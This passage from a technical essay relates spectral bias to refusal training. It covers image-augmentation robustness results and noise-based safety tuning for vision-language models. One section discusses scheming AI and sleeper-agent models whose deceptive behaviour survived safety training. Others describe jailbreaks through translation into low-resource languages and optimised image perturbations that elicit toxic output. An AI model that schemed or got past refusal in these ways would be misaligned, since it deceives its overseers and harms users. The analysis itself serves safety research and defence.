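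Two explanations fit most of these results. Spectral bias would make a model slower to learn the exceptions to a coarse rule, even if the data contain them. Alternatively, the data may be too narrow to reveal the exceptions. If "filing cabinet" appears only in requests that the model must refuse, nothing in the training set shows that a cabinet is harmless, and any learning method could wrongly treat the phrase as a reason to refuse.

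The 248 well-chosen examples worked better than 22,000 ordinary ones, which favours narrow data as the explanation. But a new loss term improved results without any new examples, which suggests that the learning process matters too. Lu and colleagues' extra stage doesn't separate the two explanations, because it both changes the model's features and adds information about which prompts are harmful.

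One of their smaller observations is closer to a test. While fine-tuning a model, they tracked its probability of refusing a plain question about how hurricanes form, which reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. A coarse rule that the model later refines could explain the rise. A shortage of ordinary questions can't easily explain it, because they made up most of the training data. But the observation covers only one prompt in one model.

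A direct experiment would hold the requests fixed and change only the rule. A researcher could invent a policy with no moral content, so that pretraining doesn't supply the answer, and write requests with four cues, such as a particular city, month, department and type of document. Fifty requests for each of the 16 combinations makes 800. Separate copies of a model would learn these rules:

- refuse if one named cue is present (sensitivity 1)
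- refuse if exactly one of two named cues is present (sensitivity 2)
- refuse if an odd number of three named cues are present (sensitivity 3)
- refuse if an odd number of all four are present (sensitivity 4)

Under every rule, half the requests should be refused, and every combination of cues has the same number of examples. If narrow data are the whole explanation, the copies should learn all four rules about equally fast. If models learn coarse rules first, the more sensitive rules should take longer, and early mistakes should follow a simpler rule. Swapping the roles of the cues would control for some being easier to detect.

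The researcher could then repeat the training with four of the 16 combinations missing. Both explanations predict mistakes on those four, but a bias towards coarse rules also predicts what the mistakes will be. The model should treat the missing combinations according to the least sensitive rule that fits the other 12. Longer training should correct mistakes on combinations that are in the data but slow to learn, but not mistakes on the missing ones.

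### Would a sudden turn to bad behaviour be high-frequency?

Scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, is a more serious problem than over-refusal. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply spectral bias to it in their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it had left the test environment. They argue that such behaviour would be a high-frequency function, so spectral bias makes training unlikely to produce it by default.

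One commenter replied that language models already change their behaviour dramatically when the prompt changes. A defender of the argument answered that a large enough network can learn any continuous function, but that the argument was about what it will learn without examples of scheming in its data. Another commenter cited experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. The models' deceptive reasoning survived safety training. These experiments show that a model can learn to change its behaviour suddenly, but not that ordinary training would teach it to, because the researchers trained the change in deliberately.

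A commenter discussing an AISafety.info introduction to inductive bias makes the more basic objection that frequency is a low-level concept, and that it isn't obvious how to judge whether a high-level behaviour such as deception is low-frequency. Nobody has shown how to do the calculation, so the argument is too vague to be very persuasive.

How high-frequency a function of text appears depends on which inputs the calculation uses and how it weights them, just as waves along a flower-shaped curve were easy to learn in the right coordinates. Suppose a model turns only when ten cues are all present. Its average sensitivity is $2 \times 10 / 2^{10}$, or about 0.02, which makes it a very low-frequency function. But at the one combination that triggers the turn, its sensitivity is 10, the highest possible. If the model already has an internal feature for "this is not a test", the same turn depends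 on that one feature and has a sensitivity of 1.

A low score doesn't make a turn likely. A model that never turns scores 0 and fits the same training data, so Belrose and Pope's conclusion could be right even though the step in their argument about frequency is unsupported.

The same arithmetic applies to gaps in refusal. A rule that fails only when ten features coincide has nearly the same sensitivity as a rule that never fails, so an average over random prompts would almost certainly miss the gap, though an attacker who searches for the combination might find it.

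### Changes to text that a tester can use

Without frequency bands, a tester can still change the form of a request in controlled ways and measure whether refusal holds.

| Change | How to vary its strength | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reword the request, then drop one element, then several | That a harmful request is still harmful |
| Tense | Compare past, present and future | That a question about the past isn't simply a history question |
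| Language | Choose languages with more or less training text | That the model answers ordinary questions well in each language |
| Spelling | Alter a growing share of the letters | That the model can still read the request |
| Format | Compare prose, lists, code and encodings such as Base64 | That any added instructions aren't causing the effect by themselves |

Each harmful request needs a harmless partner changed in the same way, so that the tester can calculate the harm gap for every version. The tester also needs to try the unaltered request. In an example from Jain and colleagues, Llama-2-70B chat refused an English request to design a bomb but answered the same request in Kannada. The English refusal shows that the Kannada answer reflects a gap in coverage rather than a general weakness.

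Sensitivity is useful here if the tester separates edits by their effect on meaning. An edit that preserves the harm should almost never change whether the model refuses, and an edit that removes the harm nearly always should. A model that refuses everything would pass the first check but fail the second. The filing-cabinet requests suit the second check because they share most of their content but differ in intent.

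This set of changes is a spectrum only by analogy. Text changes have no natural order like that of frequencies, so a change of tense is neither above nor below a translation into Kannada. The bands of an image add up to the original image, so a tester who has tried every band has covered the whole signal, but a list of text changes is never complete because someone can always invent another format. Testers also can't match the strength of two text changes, as they can with equal-energy noise in images. The similarity between a model's internal features for two requests gives a rough common scale, but it differs between models and mixes changes of meaning with changes of form. Testers should therefore report each text change by name with its harm gap, because no one can calculate what percentage of a text "spectrum" refusal training covers.

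## What image augmentation shows about covering the spectrum

Images, unlike text, have a complete set of frequency bands, so a developer could try to cover the spectrum directly by adding training images altered in every band. This is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. Researchers have tried many versions of it on image classifiers, and their results show what each kind of extra data improves and what it makes worse. They did not measure refusal, so any lesson for safety data is an inference.

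### Noise helps in one band and hurts in another

Yin and colleagues trained classifiers in several ways and compared their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a standard test that applies 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images at five severities. One classifier had normal training, and another was trained on images with Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel. A third had adversarial training, which uses images altered by optimised attacks. A fourth used AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes that an earlier search had tuned for accuracy on undamaged photographs. The table gives the results.

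| Training | Undamaged | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average damage | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96% | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 73% | 77% | 81% | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 64 |

Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency, while photographs have little at high frequencies, so the noise mostly hides fine detail. The classifier learned to rely on low frequencies, which made it more accurate on images with shot noise, a kind of grain, and less accurate on images with fog or contrast changes, which mainly alter low frequencies. By analogy, adding Gaussian noise to the harmful images in a safety fine-tuning set might strengthen refusal on grainy images and weaken it on washed-out ones.

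The last column compares each model's errors with those of the normally trained one:

$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{100}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Here $E_{k,s}(f)$ is model $f$'s error on damage of kind $k$ at severity $s$, $f_0$ is the normally trained model, and $K$ is the number of kinds. Training with Gaussian noise cut the error on shot noise from 32.3% to 7.7%, a ratio of 0.24, but raised the error on fog from 10.0% to 28.1%, a ratio of 2.80. The average error across the two fell from 21.2% to 17.9%, but the average ratio is 1.52, which would be a score of 152.

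Adversarial training can therefore have a higher average accuracy than normal training but a worse mean corruption error. A tester who summarises refusal failures across bands has a similar choice between averaging the failure rates and first dividing each by the original model's rate. The ratio penalises new failures in bands where the model used to work, which is useful for safety, but it becomes unstable if the original model hardly ever failed.

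AutoAugment improved accuracy on every kind of damage except pixelation. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test contains both. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, also removed its colour and sharpness changes and one that blanks out part of the image. AutoAugment cut the average error only from 26.9% to 23.9% in their tests, but from 22.7% to 13.9% in Yin and colleagues' tests. The networks also differed, but some of the larger gain probably came from training on changes that resemble the test.

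### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If the classifier failed on fog because it had seen too few low-frequency changes, training on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes an image at each frequency. They generated random noise with the same typical strength at each frequency, trained a classifier on images with this "fog noise", and tested it on foggy images.

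| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Matching the spectrum made the model more robust to low-frequency noise, as its heat map showed, but less accurate on fog at every severity.

A power spectrum gives the strength of each wave in a change but not its phase, or the position of its peaks and troughs. Phase determines where the waves reinforce each other to form edges and shapes. The spectrum also leaves out how the change relates to the image. For example, halving the contrast of the row 8, 6, 8, 6 gives 7.5, 6.5, 7.5, 6.5. The change is −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, which is the row's pattern at half strength with its signs flipped. Noise with the same spectrum would add that pattern with a random sign, so half the time it would raise the contrast.

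A photograph contains thousands of waves, and random noise will practically never weaken all of them at once. Training on fog noise therefore exposes a model to blotchy photographs but not to ones with reduced contrast, even though lowering contrast is much of what fog does.

Yin and colleagues suggest a further reason. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so a model can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information. If training on noise leads it to ignore low frequencies, it loses information it needs to recognise what a photograph shows.

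In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a classifier on images with altered contrast, a different low-frequency change, and got the opposite effect. The classifier became more accurate on fog, frost and brightness changes, and its error on undamaged images stayed at 11.8%. The dataset and starting model differed from those in the fog-noise experiment, but together the two results are a strong reason not to measure coverage by counting examples per band. A safety set could contain thousands of images with low-frequency noise and still fail to cover refusal on foggy images.

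### How AugMix combines image changes

AugMix, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, makes varied images that remain recognisable.

1. Pick three random chains of one to three simple changes, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and blend the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that image with the original, again with a random weight.
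4. Make a second altered image in the same way. Train the classifier on the original's label, with a penalty if its predictions for the original and the two altered images differ.

The penalty is a consistency loss. With $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the predicted probabilities for the three images, and $y$ as the correct label, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2)$$

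where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. The main cost is compute, because each training step has to process three versions of every image.

On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 26.9% with normal training. Random chains of changes cut it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full AugMix method gave 11.2%. On ImageNet, AugMix also lowered the error on undamaged images, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

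Hendrycks and colleagues left out all noise and blur, yet AugMix made the classifier much more robust to noise at middle and high frequencies without making it less robust at low ones. But blending shifted copies of an image, as AugMix does, is itself a kind of blur. For example, averaging the row 8, 6, 8, 6 with a copy shifted by one pixel, 6, 8, 6, 8, gives 7, 7, 7, 7, as a low-pass filter would. The result therefore may not show that variety alone can cover the spectrum.

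In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this kind of resemblance in training schemes built from all 512 combinations of nine image changes. For each scheme, they used the internal features of a separate classifier to measure how close the nearest altered example came to each of 15 kinds of test damage. Error tended to be lower when that example was closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 kinds.

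They then made a new test from ten kinds of image damage, chosen to be unlike the original 15 but about as hard for a normally trained model.

| Training | Error, original damage | Error, new damage | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 20% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 30% |
| Noise in random squares | 17.0% | 23.8% | 67% |

The varied methods kept most of their advantage over normal training, while the noise method lost two thirds of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues suggest that variety works because a broad set of changes is more likely to include one similar to whatever the model is later given.

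Training examples that resemble the test images can help even when they are rare. A model trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of the training images contained it. If refusal training behaves like classifier training in this respect, a safety set may need only a few examples of each kind of change.

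An experiment in the appendix of Yin and colleagues' paper fits the same explanation. They trained on every kind of image damage they could generate except one, then tested on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise was 93%, but the training images included speckle noise, which is similar. Accuracy on contrast changes was 90%, up from 82% with normal training. Accuracy on fog was 91%, less than a point above normal training, but training on Gaussian noise alone had produced only 72%, so training on varied damage removed that trade-off.

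### Adding sine waves to the mixture

Fourier-basis augmentation adds sine waves of random frequency and direction to the training images, in order to cover the spectrum more deliberately. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added these waves to AugMix. They also tested AugMix with four ordinary changes instead (brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness), so the effects of the two additions can be compared.

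| Changes in the mixture | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 53.6% |
| Waves only | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| Rotations, shears and shifts | 15.2% | 42.0% |
| Rotations, shears, shifts and waves | 11.6% | 38.6% |
| Standard AugMix | 10.9% | 36.3% |
| AugMix and four ordinary changes | 10.9% | 35.5% |
| AugMix and waves | 9.9% | 34.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the waves cut the error by one point, while the four ordinary changes didn't reduce it at all, even though they overlap with the test. On CIFAR-100-C, the waves cut the error by 1.5 points and the ordinary changes by 0.8. So the waves add something the ordinary changes don't, but they help less as the mixture grows. They removed 33% of the error when used alone, 24% when added to rotations, shears and shifts, and 9% when added to AugMix.

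Adding waves to training helped much more against attacks that also consist of waves. Soklaski and colleagues tested every frequency and direction at a norm of 2 on CIFAR-10. The most damaging wave caused an error of 83% with AugMix alone and 15% with AugMix plus waves. The test waves had a phase absent from training, so the model hadn't merely memorised particular patterns. At a norm of 4, twice that of the strongest wave in training, the worst error for the model trained with waves rose to 44%. Adding waves also made the model slightly worse on contrast changes, impulse noise and undamaged images.

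*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) adds a different wave to each colour channel, with weak waves much more common than strong ones. The resulting images look unnatural and could distort the statistics the network uses to rescale its internal values for ordinary images, so the network processes them through separate normalisation layers. The method takes about twice the compute of standard training, compared with eight times for AugMax, which searches for the most damaging mixture of changes. On ImageNet, it beat AugMax by 4.1 percentage points on damaged images and 1.6 points on undamaged ones. Random waves can therefore replace AugMax's search, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the waves from that of the different training loss.

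Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) come closest to directly comparing spectral coverage with ordinary variety in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. Their method, FourierMix, keeps AugMix's blending but replaces most of its image changes. It multiplies the strength of each frequency by a random factor and shifts its phase by a limited random amount, so that every band changes by a similar proportion. They measured the certified radius, the size up to which a change provably can't alter a model's answer.

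On CIFAR-10-C, using a consistency loss, which trains the model to give the same answer to altered copies of an image, mattered more than the choice of alterations. Without this loss, the average radius was 0.385 for AugMix and 0.388 for FourierMix, so covering the spectrum evenly made almost no difference. With the strongest consistency loss, the radius was 0.437 for AugMix and 0.460 for FourierMix. Adding an ordinary consistency loss to plain Gaussian noise training raised the radius from 0.363 to 0.439.

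Sun and colleagues also built a test with image damage centred on each frequency in turn, and FourierMix beat AugMix on it by 11.8%. That result is less surprising, because FourierMix trains on random changes to the spectrum and the test images are damaged by similar changes.

### Separate models for low and high frequencies

Training on high-frequency changes can hurt a model at low frequencies, so Saikia and colleagues trained two models and averaged their predictions. They started with AugMix, then fine-tuned a high-frequency model on Gaussian noise and blur and a low-frequency model on contrast changes. In the final version, they also penalised total variation in the first layer of the high-frequency model. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. The row 8, 6, 8, 6 has a total variation of 6, and the row 8, 8, 6, 6 has a total variation of 2,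 so the penalty favours smooth features. The table gives errors on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Pair of models | Undamaged | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both also with noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One with noise and blur, one with contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, with the smoothness penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Giving both models the extra data cut the error on damaged images by 10.1 points. Splitting that data by frequency cut it by only another 0.6. Adding the smoothness penalty cut it by a further 2.5, but Saikia and colleagues didn't test the penalty without the split, so that gain can't be attributed to specialisation. Their larger gain on the full ImageNet can't be either, because the pair of models they compared against didn't receive the extra noise, blur and contrast data.

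Running two models also doubles the compute needed for every answer. For refusal, a developer would have to decide what to do when one model refuses and the other answers. Since most of the benefit came from the added data, training one model on the combined data is the better first choice.

### Boosting rare high frequencies

Gaussian noise training teaches a model to rely less on high frequencies. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Visual Model Robustness*, recommend the opposite. They compare the spectrum of a photograph to a dataset in which a few classes have most of the examples, and argue that models underfit high frequencies as they underfit rare classes. Their method, balanced spectrum sampling, makes the spectrum of each image more even. It sets the new weight of each band in proportion to the logarithm of its power:

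$$\hat{\pi}_i = \frac{\log P_i}{\sum_j \log P_j}$$

If three bands have power 1,000, 100 and 10, their shares of the total are about 90%, 9% and 1%. Their base-10 logarithms are 3, 2 and 1, so the new weights are 50%, 33% and 17%. The logarithm limits how much the method amplifies the highest frequencies, which are often just camera noise.

Lin and colleagues applied this to one of AugMix's two altered images. Across four networks on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on noise rose by 4.0 to 6.4 percentage points. Accuracy on blur rose by less than a point, and accuracy on "digital" damage such as compression rose or fell by about half a point at most. The researchers suggest that the new step replaced some of AugMix's variety, which had helped against digital damage.

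Learning to use high frequencies and learning to ignore them both help with noise, which is odd. This may be because the rebalanced images contain amplified camera noise, which would make the method partly a form of noise training. A control that applied the same set of weights to randomly chosen bands would test whether the benefit comes specifically from boosting high frequencies.

The method appeared to improve adversarial training even more, raising one model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.9% to 55.9%. However, the paper's main text doesn't make clear whether the test images were also rebalanced. If they were, the attack was run on different images, which may have been easier to defend.

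### Penalising sensitivity in chosen bands

A developer can also change a model's frequency sensitivity without adding images. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels measures how much a small change to each pixel would matter, and its Fourier transform gives the same information for each frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use this to control which bands a classifier depends on. To make it insensitive to middle and high frequencies, they minimise

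$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the gradient's power at frequency $k$ and $N$ is the image's height in pixels. Other versions leave it sensitive mainly to middle or high frequencies, or spread the sensitivity evenly. The cost is an extra pass of gradient computation at each training step.

Because $P_k$ is a share, a model can reduce the penalty without becoming less sensitive to high frequencies. If the gradient's power is 1 at low frequencies and 3 at high ones, the high-frequency share is 75%. Raising the low-frequency power to 9 cuts that share to 25% but makes the model more fragile overall. A tester should therefore check the total sensitivity in each band as well as its share.

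*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* (2025) proposes Fourier gradient regularization, which penalises the high-frequency part of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, it more than doubled a classifier's robustness to a standard gradient-based attack and hardly changed its accuracy on unaltered images. That is a good result for a method that needs no new data, but the paper's explanation confuses the two meanings of frequency. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, so it doesn't imply that attacks will use fine detail in the image.

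Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers mainly change low frequencies, as *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also found. Penalizing only high frequencies may therefore leave a model open to low-frequency attacks. The penalty could also make gradients less useful to attackers without making the model more robust, so a fair test should include attacks that don't use gradients.

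Ordinary training settings also affect frequency sensitivity. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that L2 regularization, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the build-up of high-frequency energy in a network more than threefold. The network became over 6% more accurate on blurred images but was sensitive to Gaussian noise. A developer comparing two safety datasets should keep these settings the same, because otherwise the settings, rather than the data, could cause the difference between frequency bands.

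In large vision-language models, the text prompt also changes which image frequencies the model attends to, as Bucarelli and colleagues found with Qwen3-VL. Augmenting the images in a safety set while keeping the same question could therefore cover a frequency band for that question but not for others.

### Covering bands or adding variety?

Most of the gain in these experiments seems to come from variety, consistency training and resemblance to the test. AugMix more than halved the error on damaged images without deliberately covering the frequency spectrum, and the extra data in the paired models mattered far more than dividing it by band. Covering the bands brings a smaller benefit of its own. Adding waves to AugMix helped more than adding ordinary changes, and it closed a large gap against attacks made of waves.

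Even that comparison doesn't isolate coverage, because a sine wave is a new kind of change as well as a way to reach new frequencies. To separate the two, a researcher could take any image change, such as fog, subtract the original image to get the difference, filter the difference to one band, scale it to a fixed norm and add it back. This would make it possible to build four training sets:

| | One kind of change | Eight kinds of change |
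|---|---|---|
| **One band** | A | B |
| **Eight bands** | C | D |

All four would have the same number of altered images, strength of change, consistency loss and amount of training. If band coverage matters, C should beat A and D should beat B, mainly on damage outside the single band. If variety matters, B should beat A and D should beat C. The researcher should repeat the experiment with other single bands and other single kinds of change, because any one choice could happen to resemble the test damage.

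Filtering can make different changes look alike, so the researcher should use Mintun and colleagues' distance measure to check that B and D are more varied. The test images need unfiltered damage that differs from anything in training. Otherwise, the experiment could repeat the problem with the fog-noise model, which got better at classifying images with noise in fog's frequency band but worse at classifying foggy ones. To run the experiment on refusal, the researcher would fine-tune a vision-language model on harmful and harmless images altered in these four ways, then compare the harm gap in each band instead of the classification error.

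## Building safety data across the spectrum and judging the result

A developer could test whether augmentation helps refusal as it helps image classifiers by altering the images in a safety dataset, fine-tuning a vision-language model on them and checking what it refuses. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published attempt, and it used Gaussian noise. It found that noisy images made models more likely to produce toxic text, and that the effect was smaller after safety training with noise. But the comparison changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the noise.

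### What Gaussian noise does before any safety tuning

Wang and colleagues used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and attached a harmless picture. Any harm is therefore in the text, as in the words version of the band test. An automatic classifier scored each continuation for threats, profanity, sexual content and similar problems. They counted an attack as successful if any score exceeded 0.5.

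The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the success rates for four fairly recent models at three noise levels. The levels are standard deviations on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Model | No noise | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |
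| Ivy-VL-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |

With 1,200 prompts, the margin of error for the difference between two of these rates is about 4 points, treating them as separate samples. The rise for Llama could therefore be chance, but the other three models clearly got worse at the strongest noise. Stronger noise doesn't always do more damage. The rate for an older model, MiniGPT-4, rose from 34.8% without noise to 46.3% at a noise level of 0.20, then fell to 44.1% at 0.29.

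### Robust-VLGuard

Wang and colleagues' dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard, where the image relates to the request. The other half began as text-only safety instructions, and the researchers paired 500 of these with random photographs and left the rest as text. The general examples cover questions about photographs, charts, maths and longer writing. GPT-4V rewrote their answers because many of the originals were too short.

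During training, each image had a 70% chance of receiving noise with a random standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. The researchers trained only the vision encoder, except in MiniGPT-4, where they also trained the projection into the language model. For comparison, they tuned the same three models on 3,000 VLGuard safety examples and 5,000 general ones without noise.

The table shows toxic output for clean and noisy images. Helpfulness is the score with clean images on MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images.

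| Model | Safety tuning | Clean | Noisy | Noise gap (points) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None | 50.5% | 57.2% | 6.7 | 59.9 |
| | Ordinary | 27.7% | 39.9% | 12.2 | 42.9 |
| | With noise | 29.9% | 34.5% | 4.6 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 57.7% | 60.1% | 2.4 | 33.0 |
| | Ordinary | 50.3% | 52.3% | 2.0 | 28.8 |
| | With noise | 43.6% | 42.3% | −1.3 | 30.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 34.8% | 44.1% | 9.3 | 26.7 |
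| | Ordinary | 41.3% | 43.7% | 2.4 | 17.5 |
| | With noise | 16.0% | 16.5% | 0.5 | 26.9 |

The InternVL2 results fit the coverage hypothesis well. Ordinary safety tuning nearly halved toxic output on clean images but helped less on noisy ones, so the gap between the two widened from 6.7 to 12.2 points. When the training images included noise, the gap was 4.6 points. That 7.6-point difference is larger than the margin of error of about 5 points.

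In the other two models, the noise gap was also smallest after training with noise, but it was only 3.3 points smaller than after ordinary tuning for LLaVA and 1.9 points smaller for MiniGPT-4, both within the margin of error. Ordinary tuning didn't widen the gap in either model. In MiniGPT-4 it narrowed the gap from 9.3 to 2.4 points, but only because the model got worse on clean images. Developers should therefore report the rates on clean and noisy images along with the gap.

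### Why the result can't be credited to noise alone

Even on clean images, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 produced less toxic text after tuning on Robust-VLGuard than after ordinary tuning, by 6.7 and 25.3 points respectively. The choice of examples is a more likely explanation than the noise added in training, though the noise may also have helped. Both the test and 500 of Robust-VLGuard's safety examples pair harmful text with an irrelevant image. Wang and colleagues attribute LLaVA's weak result after ordinary tuning to a lack of such examples.

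The general examples also differ. Ordinary tuning lowered InternVL2's helpfulness by 17 points (the paper's table misprints this as 7), compared with 3.7 points for Robust-VLGuard. The ordinarily tuned model's toxicity may have been low partly because the model had become worse at answering anything.

The appendix doesn't contain a test that isolates the effect of the noise. The paper's other training experiments varied the ratio of general to safety examples, from 4:1 to 4:4, and the number of passes through the data, from one to four. Training the same models on Robust-VLGuard without noise would have shown that effect.

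Toxicity is also a poor measure of refusal. A model can continue a nasty sentence politely without refusing, and instructions for making a poison can be courteous. The experiment included no harmless requests that look harmful, so it didn't measure over-refusal.

That omission matters more than usual because the researchers trained the vision encoder, which in these models processes the picture without access to the typed request. Its output for a given picture is the same whether the request is harmful or harmless. The tuned encoder can therefore reduce toxicity on this test only by passing on image features that make the language model more careful in general, much as a system prompt urging caution would. The language model might still respond more strongly to those features when a request is harmful, but only a test with harmless requests could establish that. The 500 text-only examples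 probably contributed nothing, since an example without an image can't train a vision encoder.

Finally, the experiment didn't test any frequency band separately, because Gaussian noise alters all of them at once. The test noise was also the same kind as the training noise, and its strength was within the training range. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would handle blur or fog. In image classifiers, training on Gaussian noise reduced performance on fog.

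### Purifying the image first

Noise in the safety data gave little protection against perturbations optimised to cause toxic output. With changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, the attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on InternVL2 after noise-augmented tuning, compared with 65.0% before any tuning. Wang and colleagues therefore added a purification step, and called the combination DiffPure-VLM:

1. Resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels.
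2. Add a moderate amount of random noise.
3. Remove noise in 50 to 150 small steps with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures.
4. Give the result to the safety-tuned vision-language model.

The table shows toxic output for each model, using 50 steps. The last column repeats the rates for random noise without purification.

| Model | Safety tuning | Optimised attack | Attack after purification | Random noise |
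|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None | 65.0% | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| | Ordinary | 72.3% | 35.7% | 39.9% |
| | With noise | 70.6% | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 66.0% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| | Ordinary | 70.4% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| | With noise | 62.5% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 59.4% | 45.5% | 44.1% |
| | Ordinary | 67.6% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| | With noise | 53.7% | 13.6% | 16.5% |

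In all nine rows, purification brought the attack's success rate to within about 4 points of the rate for random noise. Purification seems to make an optimised perturbation about as harmful as ordinary noise, and the safety tuning then determines how much toxic output remains. For InternVL2, purification worked almost as well with ordinary tuning as with noise-augmented tuning, and the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance.

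Wang and colleagues explain the success by saying that purification turns the perturbation into Gaussian-like noise. Their main evidence is kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. For values $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\text{Kurt}[X] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X - \mu}{s}\right)^4\right]$$

The change to the image had a kurtosis of about 1.6 before purification and about 3.1 afterwards, close to the bell curve's value of 3.

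Kurtosis depends only on the values, not on their arrangement. The rows 8, 6, 8, 6 and 8, 8, 6, 6 have the same kurtosis but different frequencies, so the measurement doesn't show that the remaining change has the flat spectrum of Gaussian noise. A comparison of encoder features is better evidence. In that comparison, purified attack images were closer to noisy photographs than unpurified ones were.

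Purification also weakened the perturbation, cutting its standard deviation from 0.080 to 0.054 and its energy by about 55%. Resizing may account for part of the benefit. InternVL2's encoder takes 448×448-pixel images, and shrinking one to 256×256 removes about two thirds of its frequency components, all of them high. Resizing the image without the diffusion model would be an easy control.

Stronger attacks take more purification steps to counter. At a perturbation limit of 64/255, MiniGPT-4 with noise-augmented tuning produced toxic text 30.3% of the time after 50 steps and 10.6% after 100. The attacks appear to have been optimised against the vision-language model alone. An attacker who also optimised against the purifier might succeed more often.

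### Gaussian noise and band-balanced noise

The supplement gives a reason to expect noise in training to help. If $L(I)$ is the loss on image $I$ and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss on noisy copies is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[L(I + \eta)\right] \approx L(I) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_k h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $k$, or how sharply the loss bends as the image changes in that direction. Training on noisy images therefore favours a model whose loss curves less. (The supplement also argues that noise leaves the average training gradient unchanged. That can't be right in general, because noise would then have no average effect on training.)

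The sum in the formula is the same whether the directions are single pixels or the waves of a Fourier transform, so Gaussian noise puts equal weight on curvature at every frequency. To weight frequencies differently, a developer can give each one its own noise strength $\sigma_k$, which changes the added term to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 h_k$.

Higher bands contain many more frequencies, so weighting every frequency equally gives those bands more total weight. The table divides the spectrum of a 224-pixel image into four bands, placing each component by the larger of its horizontal and vertical frequencies.

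| Band (cycles across the image) | Share of Gaussian noise | Share of band-balanced noise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 14 to 28 | 4.7% | 25% |
| 28 to 56 | 18.8% | 25% |
| 56 to 112 | 75% | 25% |

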